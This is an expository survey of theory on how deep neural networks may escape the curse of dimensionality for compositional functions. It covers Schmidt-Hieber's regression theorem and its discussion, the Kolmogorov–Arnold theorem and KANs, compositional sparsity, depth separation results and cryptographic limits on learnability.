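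It remains to bound how these errors add up. Suppose the part $h$ should receive the pair of numbers $u$, but the groups of neurons on the level before deliver a slightly different pair $\tilde u$. Let $\tilde h$ be the group that replaces $h$. Then

$$|h(u)-\tilde h(\tilde u)|\;\le\;|h(u)-h(\tilde u)|+|h(\tilde u)-\tilde h(\tilde u)| .$$

The second term is at most $\delta$. The first is the effect of feeding slightly wrong inputs into the right function, which is at most $\lambda\delta$ if $h$ has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ in the maximum norm. Repeating this at every level bounds the error of the whole network by

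$$\delta\,\big(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots+\lambda^{\log_2d-1}\big).$$

The argument requires a uniform error bound, because a group that is accurate only on average might be inaccurate at the values the previous level produces.

Under the assumptions of Poggio and colleagues, $\lambda$ is at most 1, and the total error is at most $\delta\log_2d$. The network therefore needs on the order of $(d-1)(\log_2d/\varepsilon)^{2/s}$ neurons. They state the result as $(d-1)\varepsilon^{-2/s}$ and absorb the effect of depth into the constant. For general functions with $s$ derivatives, shallow networks need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ neurons.

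### When the errors multiply

With $\lambda=2$, the sum for the tree is $d-1$, which is still polynomial in $d$. But two-input parts can also form a chain,

$$h_{d-1}\big(\dots h_3(h_2(h_1(x_1,x_2),x_3),x_4)\dots,x_d\big),$$

in which an error in the first part passes through all the others. The sum is then $2^{d-1}-1$. The table gives the number of neurons that these bounds require for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $s=2$, with all other constants set to 1.

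| $d$ | Shallow network, general function | Tree, $\lambda=1$ | Tree, $\lambda=2$ | Chain, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $10^4$ | 210 | 490 | 8,890 |
| 64 | $10^{32}$ | 3,780 | 39,690 | $5.8\times10^{21}$ |
| 1024 | $10^{512}$ | 102,300 | 10.5 million | $9\times10^{311}$ |

A better proof could not remove the exponential growth for chains of Lipschitz parts. Let $h_1$ be any function with Lipschitz constant 1, and let every later part ignore its new variable and apply the tent function from Yarotsky's construction, which has slope 2. The chain then applies a sawtooth with $2^{d-3}$ teeth to $h_1(x_1,x_2)$. This sawtooth rises from 0 at 0 to 1 at $2^{-(d-2)}$. The unit square has room for $4^{d-3}$ pyramids of height $2^{-(d-2)}$, and $h_1$ can include or omit each one. Any two different choices give functions $f$ that differ by 1 at the top of some pyramid. Describing $f$ with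 an error below 1/2 therefore takes at least $4^{d-3}$ bits, or $2.5\times10^{58}$ for $d=100$, whatever the method.

Low-dimensional parts allow an escape from the curse only if the product of the Lipschitz constants along each path through the function grows at most polynomially with $d$. A balanced tree with a fixed $\lambda$ meets this condition because its paths have length $\log_2d$.

The exponent $d/s$ in the table's shallow column is the best possible for general functions with $s$ derivatives, but a shallow network might do better on the smaller class of tree functions. Poggio and colleagues point out that ruling this out requires separate lower bounds, which exist only for particular functions.

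Their general theorem covers any arrangement of parts without loops. If part $v$ has $t_v$ inputs and $s_v$ derivatives, the number of neurons needed for error $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sum_v\varepsilon^{-t_v/s_v}$. A part with many inputs therefore needs few neurons if it is smooth enough, as does a rough part with few inputs. For example, $|x_1^2-x_2^2|$ has a kink, so treating it as a general Lipschitz function of two variables gives a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Treating it as a polynomial followed by the absolute value reduces the bound to order $\varepsilon^{-1}$.

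The network's connections must include those of the function, but they need not match them exactly. Different groups of neurons also don't have to share weights, as they normally do in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on a standard set of small photographs, one with shared weights and one without. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks with two and five layers, which supports the researchers' view that the main advantage comes from each neuron taking input from only a small patch of the image.

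### Schmidt-Hieber's theorem

The construction above requires full knowledge of $f$ and its parts. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, asked how well a network can do with only $n$ noisy samples when nobody knows the parts or how they connect. The inputs lie in the unit cube, the noise is standard normal, and the target is a composition of stages,

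$$f=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\dots\circ g_0 .$$

Stage $g_i$ turns one list of numbers into another. Each entry of the new list is a function $h$ of at most $t_i$ entries of the old one, where $h$ has smoothness $s_i$ and its size and derivatives are bounded by $K$. Smoothness can be a fraction, and for $s_i$ between 0 and 1 it means that $|h(x)-h(y)|\le K|x-y|^{s_i}$. The eight-input tree has three stages, all with $t_i=2$.

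Rough later stages magnify errors from earlier ones. If a later part is a square root, which has smoothness $1/2$, an error of 0.0001 in its input can become 0.01 in its output. The theorem accounts for this through the effective smoothness of stage $i$,

$$s_i^*=s_i\prod_{\ell=i+1}^q\min(s_\ell,1).$$

A later stage with smoothness 1 or more leaves it unchanged. The estimation rate is then the slowest of the rates for the separate stages:

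$$\phi_n=\max_{i=0,\dots,q}\;n^{-\frac{2s_i^*}{2s_i^*+t_i}} .$$

Schmidt-Hieber proved that if a suitable deep ReLU network nearly minimises the training error, its expected squared error is at most $C\phi_n\log^3n$. The number of inputs $d$ does not appear in the exponent of $n$ in $\phi_n$.

No method can do better over the whole class, except by logarithmic factors. This lower bound holds when the inputs are spread fairly evenly over the cube, $K$ is large enough, and no part takes more inputs than there were numbers at any earlier stage. Schmidt-Hieber proves it by simplifying every stage except the slowest one. The earlier stages pass their inputs on unchanged, and the later ones only apply a power such as the square root. The slowest stage contains a sum of small bumps, each present or absent, and $n$ noisy samples are not enough to tell which bumps are present.

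For parts with two inputs and $s=2$, the exponent is $4/(4+2)=2/3$. Without the logarithmic factor, halving the squared error takes $2^{3/2}$, or about 2.8, times as much data, compared with 67 million times for general functions of 100 variables. Including the factor $\log^3n$ raises the 2.8 to about 4.5 at a million samples, although Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artefact of the proof. If the final output passes through a square root, the effective smoothness of the earlier parts falls from 2 to 1, and the exponent drops to $1/2$.

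A stage can also combine all $d$ variables without worsening the rate if it is very smooth. In an additive model, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$, the final sum has $t=d$ but is infinitely differentiable. The functions of one variable therefore determine the rate, $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$.

### Why wavelets are slower

Wavelets are localised waves at many scales and positions. A wavelet estimator represents $f$ as a sum of products of wavelets, one factor for each variable, and estimates the coefficients from the samples. Schmidt-Hieber compared this estimator with networks on functions of the form $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$, where $h$ has smoothness $s\le1$.

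At scale $2^{-j}$ there are on the order of $2^{jd}$ products of wavelets. Because $f$ varies along a diagonal while the wavelets follow the axes, some choice of $h$ gives a fixed fraction of these products coefficients of order $2^{-j(2s+d)/2}$. The estimator can leave out a coefficient, which adds its square to the error, or estimate it, which adds a variance of at least $1/n$. The two costs are equal at the scale where $2^{j(2s+d)}=n$. Adding them up over all the coefficients there gives a squared error of order

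$$\frac{2^{jd}}n=n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}} .$$

This is the classical rate, with its full dependence on $d$. For $s=1$ and $d=100$, halving the squared error takes about $2\times10^{15}$ times as much data with wavelets and 2.8 times as much with networks, again ignoring logarithms.

### What the theorem assumes

The conditions are easiest to judge with numbers, so this example uses the eight-input tree with $s=2$ and a million samples, with the unspecified constants set to 1.

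- The network must have at least about 180 layers. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in a published *Correction*, changed this condition, which lowers the figure to about 120. They also note that the constant in the error bound depends on the constants hidden in the other conditions.
- Each layer must have at least on the order of $n\phi_n$ neurons, here 100. With 120 layers, a fully connected network of this width has about 1.2 million weights.
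- Only on the order of $n\phi_n\log n$ of these weights, here about 1,400, may differ from zero. The estimator has to find out which ones.
- All weights lie between $-1$ and 1. This rules out the steep ramps and enormous weights that other constructions need.
- The network must come close to the lowest training error that any network in the class can reach. If its expected training error exceeds that minimum by $\Delta$, and $\Delta$ is larger than $\phi_n\log^3n$, then its error on new data is also of order $\Delta$. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for training that stops far from the best fit.
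- The dimension $d$, the number of stages and their smoothness all stay fixed while $n$ grows, and the constant $C$ may depend on them in any way.

The proof shows how large such constants can be. Its network for a single part with $t$ inputs has up to $141\,(t+s+1)^{3+t}M(m+6)$ nonzero weights. Here $M=100$ sets the resolution and $m=20$ sets the precision of the multiplications. For $t=s=2$ this limit is 1.1 billion, about a thousand times the number of samples. The bound on how errors spread from stage to stage also contains a product of constants, as in the argument for the tree. If every part has $K=1$ and $s=2$, each additional stage multiplies the product by 4.

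### The discussion in the Annals of Statistics

The *Annals of Statistics* published the theorem in 2020 with four comments, each titled *Discussion of: “Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function”*. They came from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), Shamir (2020), Kutyniok (2020), and Kohler and Langer. Schmidt-Hieber replied in *Rejoinder* (2020).

The most serious objection concerning the curse of dimensionality came from Ghorbani and colleagues, who asked whether the general theorem, as proved, breaks the curse at all. The theorem bounds the error by $C(d)$ times a good rate, but only when the number of samples $n$ exceeds a threshold $n_0(d)$, and it specifies neither $C(d)$ nor $n_0(d)$. They worked out the threshold for additive models, where the proof treats the sum of $d$ numbers as one part with $d$ inputs and smoothness proportional to $d$.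 The proof then requires $n$ to be much larger than $d^d$, which is $10^{10}$ for $d=10$ and $10^{200}$ for $d=100$. They noted that learning an additive model does not take that many samples, and that splitting the sum into $\log_2 d$ levels of pairwise sums might repair the proof.

Schmidt-Hieber answered that the paper was about rates and had not tried to keep the constants small. For additive models, one can build a separate network for each $f_i$ and add the $d$ outputs. According to the rejoinder, the bound then grows only linearly with $d$. The sketch seems to give a somewhat higher power, because the networks' uniform errors add up before squaring. Any fixed power of $d$ would be enough for tractability, however, so this answers the objection for additive models. The exchange does not settle how the bound depends on $d$ for general compositions, though the chain of tent functions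 shows that the dependence cannot always be polynomial.

Ghorbani and colleagues also doubted that real networks are sparse. They examined VGG-19, an image classifier with 143 million weights trained on about 1.2 million images. The weights in its first large fully connected layer are nearly normally distributed, with no sign that most of them are zero. Schmidt-Hieber replied that pruning methods can remove about 90% of the weights in such layers after training without loss of performance. But 10% of the 123 million weights in VGG-19's fully connected layers is still about ten times the number of images, while the theorem requires far fewer nonzero weights than samples.

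A third objection concerned the training algorithm. Ghorbani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers on two functions of 500 variables. Both functions apply a smooth curve to a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the theorem suggests nearly the same rate, about $1/n$, for both. The networks learned the first function from relatively few samples but had difficulty with the second at every depth, even with 250,000 samples. The second curve was built to be uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree 4 or less when the weighted sum follows a normal distribution.

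According to Schmidt-Hieber's rejoinder, Shamir likewise argued that statistical guarantees should cover specific learning methods. Schmidt-Hieber replies that the theorem isolates the effect of training in the single quantity $\Delta$, and agrees that this moves the difficulty to estimating $\Delta$. He also cites simulations in which deep networks came close to the theoretical bounds, but says the specific constructions in the proof could be learned only with careful initialisation.

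Kutyniok wanted function classes to be defined independently of the method, while Shamir preferred to assume that the target is itself a neural network. Schmidt-Hieber sees advantages in both approaches and defends compositions as a natural class that includes many models statisticians already use. Classes defined independently of the method also allow comparisons between methods, such as the one with wavelets.

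### Networks without the sparsity condition

Kohler and Langer showed in their comment that sparsity is unnecessary for the rate. The parts can differ in smoothness and number of inputs, but each must have at least one derivative. A fully connected ReLU network with a fixed number of neurons per layer then reaches the same rate, up to a factor $\log^4n$, if its depth grows at the right speed with $n$. For parts with two inputs and $s=2$, the depth is of order $n^{1/6}$. This removes the need to search for the nonzero weights, but the theorem still assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of the training error.

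Since the width is fixed, this network has only about $n^{1/6}$ weights, while the sparse network needs about $n^{1/3}$. The saving is the same doubling of the exponent that very deep networks achieve by packing many values into one weight. Schmidt-Hieber points out in the rejoinder that such deep networks need weights that depend discontinuously on the target, which may make them unstable to learn. Kohler and Langer had already addressed a related concern, that their weights can exceed 1, saying they know of no result in which small weights improve the rate.

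The composition assumption predates its use with neural networks. Horowitz and Mammen used it in 2007 for nested sums of functions of one variable, and reached the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+1)}$ with smoothing splines. Fast rates for compositional functions are therefore possible without networks, at least when the form of the composition is known. For networks with smooth activation functions, Bauer and Kohler proved a forerunner of Schmidt-Hieber's result in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*.

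Both sparse networks and Kohler and Langer's networks have fewer effective parameters than samples. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, removed this restriction by measuring the size of the weights instead of their number. They treat a deep network as a sequence of shallow networks, which may be arbitrarily wide, with $d_\ell$ numbers passing from one to the next. Let $V_\ell$ be the variation norm of the $\ell$-th shallow network, as defined for Barron functions, and $\lambda_\ell$ its Lipschitz constant. If the training error is small enough, the squared error on new data is of order $R/\sqrt n$, where, up to factors for the size of the inputs and outputs,

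$$R=\Big(\prod_\ell\lambda_\ell\Big)\sum_\ell\frac{V_\ell}{\lambda_\ell}\sqrt{d_\ell+d_{\ell-1}} .$$

A bounded variation norm is a much milder condition on a part with few inputs than on the whole function. A function of $t$ inputs needs about $(t+3)/2$ derivatives to satisfy it, which is 2.5 for two inputs and 51.5 for a hundred. However, the result still contains the product of Lipschitz constants, and it assumes that training finds the global minimum of the training error plus a penalty on the weights.

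Jacot and colleagues tested the bound on a function that first maps 15 inputs to 3 numbers and then maps these to 20 outputs. As the amount of data grew, deep networks improved faster than shallow networks and kernel methods. The bound predicted the speed of improvement well, but its value was about $10^7$ times too large.

Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, limit the product, over all layers, of the root-sum-of-squares size of the weights. This is closer to the penalty on squared weights that people use in practice. Their networks may also be arbitrarily wide. The price is a slower rate, whose exponent depends on the number of levels. For a binary tree with $s=2$, their formula gives a squared error of order

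$$n^{-1/(4\log_2d+2)} .$$

| $d$ | Exponent, Schmidt-Hieber | Factor in $n$ that halves the squared error | Exponent, Huang and colleagues | Factor in $n$ that halves the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 1/14 | 16,384 |
| 1024 | 2/3 | 2.8 | 1/42 | $4.4\times10^{12}$ |

By this bound, reaching a squared error of $\varepsilon$ takes $\varepsilon^{-2}d^{\,4\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}$ samples, if the constant in front is 1. The growth in $d$ is polynomial at any fixed error, which avoids the curse, but the bound falls short of tractability because the power of $d$ rises as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their rates are the best possible for such networks, and they too assume that training finds the exact minimiser of the training error.

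### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

All these results assume that $f$ has low-dimensional parts. A famous theorem seems to make the assumption unnecessary. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov, building on work by his student Vladimir Arnold, proved that every continuous function on the unit cube has the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^d\psi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big),$$

where all the $\Phi_q$ and $\psi_{q,p}$ are continuous functions of one variable. The inner functions $\psi_{q,p}$ are the same for every $f$. Addition is perfectly smooth, so every continuous function is a composition of parts with one input.

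These parts cannot always have two derivatives of moderate size. If they did, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem would give the rate $n^{-4/5}$ for every continuous function in every dimension. Counting bits shows why they cannot. Suppose every Lipschitz function $f$ had such a representation in which all the parts have Lipschitz constants of at most $\Lambda$. Describing a Lipschitz function of one variable to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes a number of bits proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so for fixed $d$ and $\Lambda$, describing $f$ would too. But Lipschitz functions of $d$ variables take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ bits, which is a contradiction for $d\ge2$ and small $\varepsilon$, however large $\Lambda$ is.

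The roughness is easy to see in a simpler version of the representation, which Schmidt-Hieber published in 2021. Write each $x_p$ in binary and interleave the digits of all the variables into a single number $z$, using base 3 and writing 2 for each binary 1. For $x_1=0.101\dots$ and $x_2=0.011\dots$, this gives $z=0.200222\dots$ in base 3. Since $z$ determines all the inputs, $f(x)=g(z)$ for some function $g$ of one variable, and $z$ is a sum of functions of the single variables. These inner functions jump at every binary fraction. (Kolmogorov's $2d+1$ terms serve to make them continuous.)

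The outer function is very rough as well. To fix the first $j$ digits of every $x_p$, one needs the first $dj$ digits of $z$. Moving $z$ by $3^{-dj}$ can therefore change the inputs by about $2^{-j}$, and a Lipschitz function $f$ by as much. This gives $g$ a smoothness of only

$$\frac{\log2}{d\log3}\approx\frac{0.63}d .$$

For $d=100$ the smoothness exponent is 0.0063, and the estimation rate for such a function of one variable is $n^{-0.012}$. This is slower than the classical rate of $n^{-0.020}$ for Lipschitz functions of 100 variables. The representation reduces the number of variables in each part, but the curse remains because the parts are so rough.

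Other versions of the theorem make the inner functions Lipschitz, but Vitushkin and Henkin showed in the 1960s that the inner functions cannot all be continuously differentiable if the same ones must work for every continuous $f$. In 1989 Girosi and Poggio concluded that the theorem is irrelevant to neural networks, because the inner functions are so rough and the outer ones depend on $f$ in a complicated way. Kůrková replied in 1991 that networks need only approximate these functions, which they can always do. Her argument shows that an approximation exists but does not reduce the number of neurons needed.

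### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024 Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed a network design based on the theorem. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection applies its own adjustable function of one variable instead of multiplying by a weight, and each neuron only adds up the results. These functions are splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. A KAN can have any number of layers and any width, so it isn't limited to the two layers and $2d+1$ terms of Kolmogorov's formula.

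Liu and colleagues proved that if $f$ equals a KAN whose one-variable functions all have four continuous derivatives, then replacing each of these functions with a cubic spline of $G$ pieces gives a uniform error of at most $CG^{-4}$. They described this as beating the curse of dimensionality, since $d$ does not appear in the exponent. The proof adds up errors from layer to layer, much as for the binary tree, and the theorem has the same two gaps. The constant $C$ depends on $f$ and its representation, so it may depend exponentially on $d$. Kolmogorov's theorem also does not provide the smooth representation that the result assumes. The result therefore applies to compositional functions whose nonlinear parts have one input, and earlier composition theorems already gave ordinary networks dimension-free exponents for such functions.

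The experiments were the newer contribution. On formulas with a known smooth structure, KANs' error often fell faster than ordinary networks' as the number of parameters grew. In one test on a differential equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters was 100 times more accurate than an ordinary network with about 10,000. Liu and colleagues also reported that KANs typically trained about ten times more slowly for the same number of parameters.

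Later comparisons found a smaller advantage for KANs. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters or used the same number of arithmetic operations. KANs did better at fitting symbolic formulas, while ordinary networks did better on image, text and audio tasks and on standard machine learning problems. When given spline activation functions, ordinary networks matched or surpassed KANs on the formulas too, which suggests that the splines mattered more than the arrangement taken from Kolmogorov. Wang, Siegel, Liu and Hou (2024) compared KANs theoretically with ordinary networks whose activations are powers of ReLU. A KAN can reproduce such a network of similar size, and such a network can reproduce a KAN using about $G$ times as many parameters. So if $G$ grows at most polynomially with $d$, these ordinary networks escape the curse in the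 number of parameters on every function class where KANs do.

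## Whether real tasks are built from low-dimensional parts

The rates for compositional functions matter in practice only if real tasks are built from low-dimensional parts. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, argue that essentially every task a computer can carry out is built this way. They call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many parts, each with at most a fixed number of inputs. They state that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, and Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a proof for functions of bits.

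### From a program to a network

1. Suppose a program computes the target in $T$ steps, where $T$ grows at most polynomially with the number of input bits. The program can run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time.
2. Write the contents of the tape after each step as one row of a table. Each entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above, so a circuit of fixed size computes it, and about $T^2$ logic gates reproduce the whole run. Danhofer and colleagues use a more economical construction with on the order of $T\log T$ gates. For a million steps, that is about 20 million gates instead of a trillion, up to constants.
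3. A tree of $k-1$ gates with two inputs replaces any gate with $k$ inputs.
4. One or two ReLU neurons replace each gate. On the bits 0 and 1, $\sigma(x+y-1)$ computes "and", while $\sigma(x+y)-2\sigma(x+y-1)$ computes "exactly one of the two".

The resulting deep network has polynomial size. For example, a network of 1,566 neurons can compute whether a 784-pixel black-and-white image has an odd number of white pixels.

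Few functions of bits can be computed efficiently. There are $2^{2^d}$ yes-or-no functions of $d$ bits, and too few small circuits to compute them all. For $d=100$, most functions need more than $10^{27}$ gates.

Poggio and Fraser note that "polynomially many" is meaningful only for a sequence of functions with growing $d$, and give the example of detecting a car in larger and larger images. For a single task with 784 pixels, any number of parts is below some power of 784, so the theorem does not limit how many parts the task can have.

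### From bits to real numbers

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) extends the argument to real inputs by rounding each one to $b$ bits. If the target has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the maximum norm, rounding changes its value by at most $L2^{-b}$, so about $\log_2(L/\varepsilon)$ bits per input keep the change within $\varepsilon$. The network's size is then polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas smoothness-based rates require a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

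This extension leaves open how the running time may grow with the dimension $d$. Poggio's definition of "efficient" bounds the running time by a polynomial in the number of bits per input, but only for a fixed $d$, so it allows a factor of $2^d$. Poggio and Fraser require a polynomial in $d$ but do not mention precision. Escaping the curse at every accuracy requires a bound that is polynomial in both $d$ and the number of bits.

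The network also receives the bits of $x$ instead of $x$. A ReLU network that had to extract the bits would need steep ramps and would make mistakes on narrow strips of the input space. This hardly matters for digital images, because their pixels are already whole numbers.

The circuit argument doesn't depend on smoothness, since a gate only has to be right on bits. The "exactly one" gate extends to real numbers as $x+y-2xy$, which has Lipschitz constant 2 in the maximum norm. By the error bound for chains, a hundred such gates in a row could magnify an error by $2^{100}$. A digital circuit prevents this by rounding after each gate. For example, the function $\sigma(2t-\frac12)-\sigma(2t-\frac32)$ maps values between 0 and $\frac14$ to 0 and values between $\frac34$ and 1 to 1.

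Without a smoothness condition on the parts, however, every continuous real-valued function is compositionally sparse, because Kolmogorov's theorem shows that it can be built from only $4d^2+4d$ parts with one or two inputs, counting each addition as a part. Poggio and Fraser therefore require the parts to have bounded first derivatives when they apply the result to networks. A bound greater than 1 is still not enough, as the chain of tent functions showed. Poggio and Fraser's claim that compositional sparsity and efficient computability are equivalent also needs a limit on how large the product of the slopes along a chain can get.

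Huang and colleagues cite the link to computability as a reason their learning rates apply broadly. But the exponent in their rate for trees shrinks as the number of levels grows, and the circuit of a long computation can have many levels.

### Reasoning from success to structure

Many researchers infer the structure of tasks from the success of deep learning. Networks learn to classify images with a million pixels, but no method could learn general smooth functions of that many variables, so these researchers conclude that the tasks must have special structure. The proposed explanation is that short programs can compute the tasks and that training amounts to program synthesis, a search for a simple program that fits the data.

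The best evidence comes from networks whose internal computations researchers have analysed. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and much later began to answer the rest correctly. By then its weights represented each number by sines and cosines of a few angles, and the network added the angles with trigonometric identities. Olah and colleagues (2020) traced how a neuron that responds to cars in an image classifier combines the outputs of neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies.

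These cases show that training can find compositional solutions. They are a small selection, though, and modular addition has a short program by design.

Efficient computability cannot explain why neural networks succeed where other methods fail. A trained network is itself a composition of additions, multiplications and activation functions, each with one or two inputs, so if it does well on a task, some efficiently computable function does well on that task. The same is true of a kernel method or a search for the most similar training image, since these also run on computers.

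The success of neural networks on real tasks also doesn't establish which structure is responsible. Danhofer and colleagues discuss two alternatives to compositional sparsity: data near a low-dimensional set, and targets that depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Barron functions are another candidate. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, treat compositional sparsity as one of several possible assumptions and think the choice should depend on the application.

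### Functions that need depth

Theorems about depth seem to support composition more than rival explanations. If tasks consist of successive steps, removing layers from a network should make it perform worse, and this is provably true for some functions.

| Function | Number of inputs | Deep network | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth with 524,288 teeth | 1 | 40 neurons | at least 1,048,575 neurons |
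| Product of 512 real numbers | 512 | about 2,000 neurons | $2^{512}$ neurons |
| Rapidly oscillating function of $\lvert x\rvert$ | $d$ | polynomial in $d$ | exponential in $d$ |

Matus Telgarsky used the same kind of sawtooth as in Yarotsky's construction. A deep network can build one by applying the tent function 20 times, using two neurons each time. A network with one hidden layer needs about a million neurons to copy it exactly, because each neuron adds at most one kink. With far fewer neurons, such a network crosses the height $\frac12$ too rarely and misses most of the teeth, so it is also inaccurate on average. Telgarsky's general theorem compares networks of different depths in the same way. But the sawtooth has a single input, so this exponential gap is unrelated to the number of inputs.

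The product of 512 numbers is Max Tegmark's example, from Poggio, Tenenbaum and Tegmark's debate *On Compositionality* (2016). Multiplying the numbers in pairs takes 511 multiplications in nine levels, and each multiplication takes four neurons. With only one hidden layer, the network needs $2^{512}$ neurons if it must reach any desired accuracy on real inputs without growing in size. But if every input is $1$ or $-1$, the product is a zigzag function of the sum of the inputs, and one hidden layer with 512 neurons computes it exactly.

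Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved the result about functions of $|x|$, in which the number of inputs does matter. A single neuron varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies on one line. The transform of a network with one hidden layer and few neurons therefore lies on a few lines, which the input distribution thickens into tubes, while the transform of the target spreads over all directions. A network with two hidden layers can first add up the squares $x_j^2$ and then apply a function of one variable to the sum.

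Poggio concluded in a 2025 note that depth is a "mathematical necessity" for representing compositionally sparse functions efficiently. The theorems prove this only for particular functions that are far from natural. Safran, Eldan and Shamir showed in 2019 that the gap between deep and shallow networks for functions of $|x|$ depends on rapid oscillation. If the Lipschitz constant stays fixed as $d$ grows, a network with one hidden layer of size polynomial in $d$ can approximate these functions to any fixed accuracy.

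### Easy to compute but impossible to learn

The strongest objection to the computability argument comes from cryptography. In 1986 Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed functions that are easy to compute but look random to anyone without the key.

They start from a generator $G$, which stretches $d$ random bits into $2d$ bits that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Let $G_0$ and $G_1$ be the two halves of its output. A secret key $k$ of $d$ bits then defines

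$$f_k(x)=\text{first bit of }\;G_{x_d}\big(\cdots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(k))\cdots\big).$$

Computing $f_k(x)$ takes $d$ applications of $G$, so a deep network of polynomial size represents $f_k$ exactly.

Yet no efficient algorithm can learn $f_k$. Suppose an efficient algorithm could predict $f_k$ on new inputs with 60% accuracy. On a truly random function it would get 50%, since the values it was trained on carry no information about the others. The algorithm would therefore distinguish $f_k$ from a random function, and one could use it to build an efficient test that breaks $G$. The argument applies to every architecture and every training method that runs in polynomial time.

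The obstacle is computing time, since few samples are needed. For $d=128$ there are $2^{128}$ keys, and a learner with unlimited time could try them all on 900 random examples. The chance that any key with an error rate above 10% fits every example is below 1%.

The result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved this, but much of cryptography depends on it. Danhofer and colleagues accept the objection and conclude that compositional sparsity is not enough for efficient learning.

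### What makes a composition learnable

One reply is that training data may reveal the intermediate results. A gate with two inputs is a table with four entries, so anyone who can see its inputs and output learns it quickly. If a circuit has a million gates and known wiring, and every input combination that can occur at a gate occurs in at least 1% of runs, then about 2,000 recorded runs reveal all the corresponding table entries with 99% probability. Such records would also reveal a pseudorandom function, because they would contain its key.

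Danhofer and colleagues connect this to a 2023 theorem by Eran Malach, which shows that even simple models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) can learn any efficiently computable function from suitable step-by-step data. They conjecture that language models benefit from written reasoning for the same reason. This is plausible for worked solutions in text, but a photograph labelled "cat" comes without intermediate results. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, goes further and derives "practical learnability of the composite function" from efficient computability, but this follows only if the data show what each part does.

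Another reply is to assume more than computability. Danhofer and colleagues point to staircase functions such as

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4,\qquad x_j=\pm1 .$$

Each term adds one variable to the term before it, so a network can learn the short terms first and build the long ones on them. A function with only the last term is much harder to learn by gradient training. One cited method learns a polynomial with $s$ terms in $d$ such variables from on the order of $s^2d$ samples.

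Convolutional networks for images fix the wiring in advance by connecting each neuron to a small patch. Language needs wiring that changes with the sentence. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn to select the few earlier words that matter. To complete "The red apple fell from the", a model mainly needs "apple", "fell" and "from". According to both papers, it remains an open question whether training can recover unknown wiring without data on the intermediate results.

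### Arguments from physics

We are also assuming that real tasks are efficiently computable. In a 2026 essay, Poggio doubts that this holds for everything the brain does, and names emotions, drives and the regulation of the body as possible exceptions. Even if a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, it may need exponential time to do so.

In the debate with Poggio and Tenenbaum, Tegmark gave a physical reason to expect tasks to be simple. The energy functions of fundamental physics are polynomials of degree at most 4 that couple only neighbouring points and are the same everywhere. A general quadratic polynomial in ten variables has 66 coefficients, but in Tegmark's example only two remain once interactions are local and the same at every position.

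Such energies lead to simple classifiers. If images of cats have probability density proportional to $e^{-H_{\rm cat}(x)}$, and images of dogs likewise, then the logarithm of the odds that $x$ shows a cat is

$$H_{\rm dog}(x)-H_{\rm cat}(x)+\text{constant}.$$

For a million pixels, a general quadratic $H$ has about $5\times10^{11}$ coefficients, but one whose interactions are local and the same everywhere has only a few.

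The argument is weakest where it moves from particles to pixels. The probability of an image is a sum over all the scenes, lighting conditions and camera positions that could have produced it. Even if each scene has a simple energy, the logarithm of the sum need not be simple. No known efficient algorithm computes such sums in general, even when every variable takes only two values and interacts only with its neighbours.

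Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick also argue in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* that nature often produces data through a hierarchy of simple steps, which a deep network could undo one at a time. But a simple step may not have a simple inverse. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz proved in 2004 that if factoring large numbers is hard, there are one-way functions in which every output bit depends on only four input bits. Local rules could then generate data whose causes are infeasible to recover. The physical argument makes it plausible that many tasks are simple, but it doesn't show that recognizing data is as easy as generating it.

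### Looking for parts in real tasks

A convincing experiment would train a model on a real task, with each part of the model limited to a few inputs, and report its error on new data, the number of parts, the number of inputs to each part, and how slopes multiply along paths through the model. Repeating this at several input sizes $d$ would show how these quantities change with $d$.

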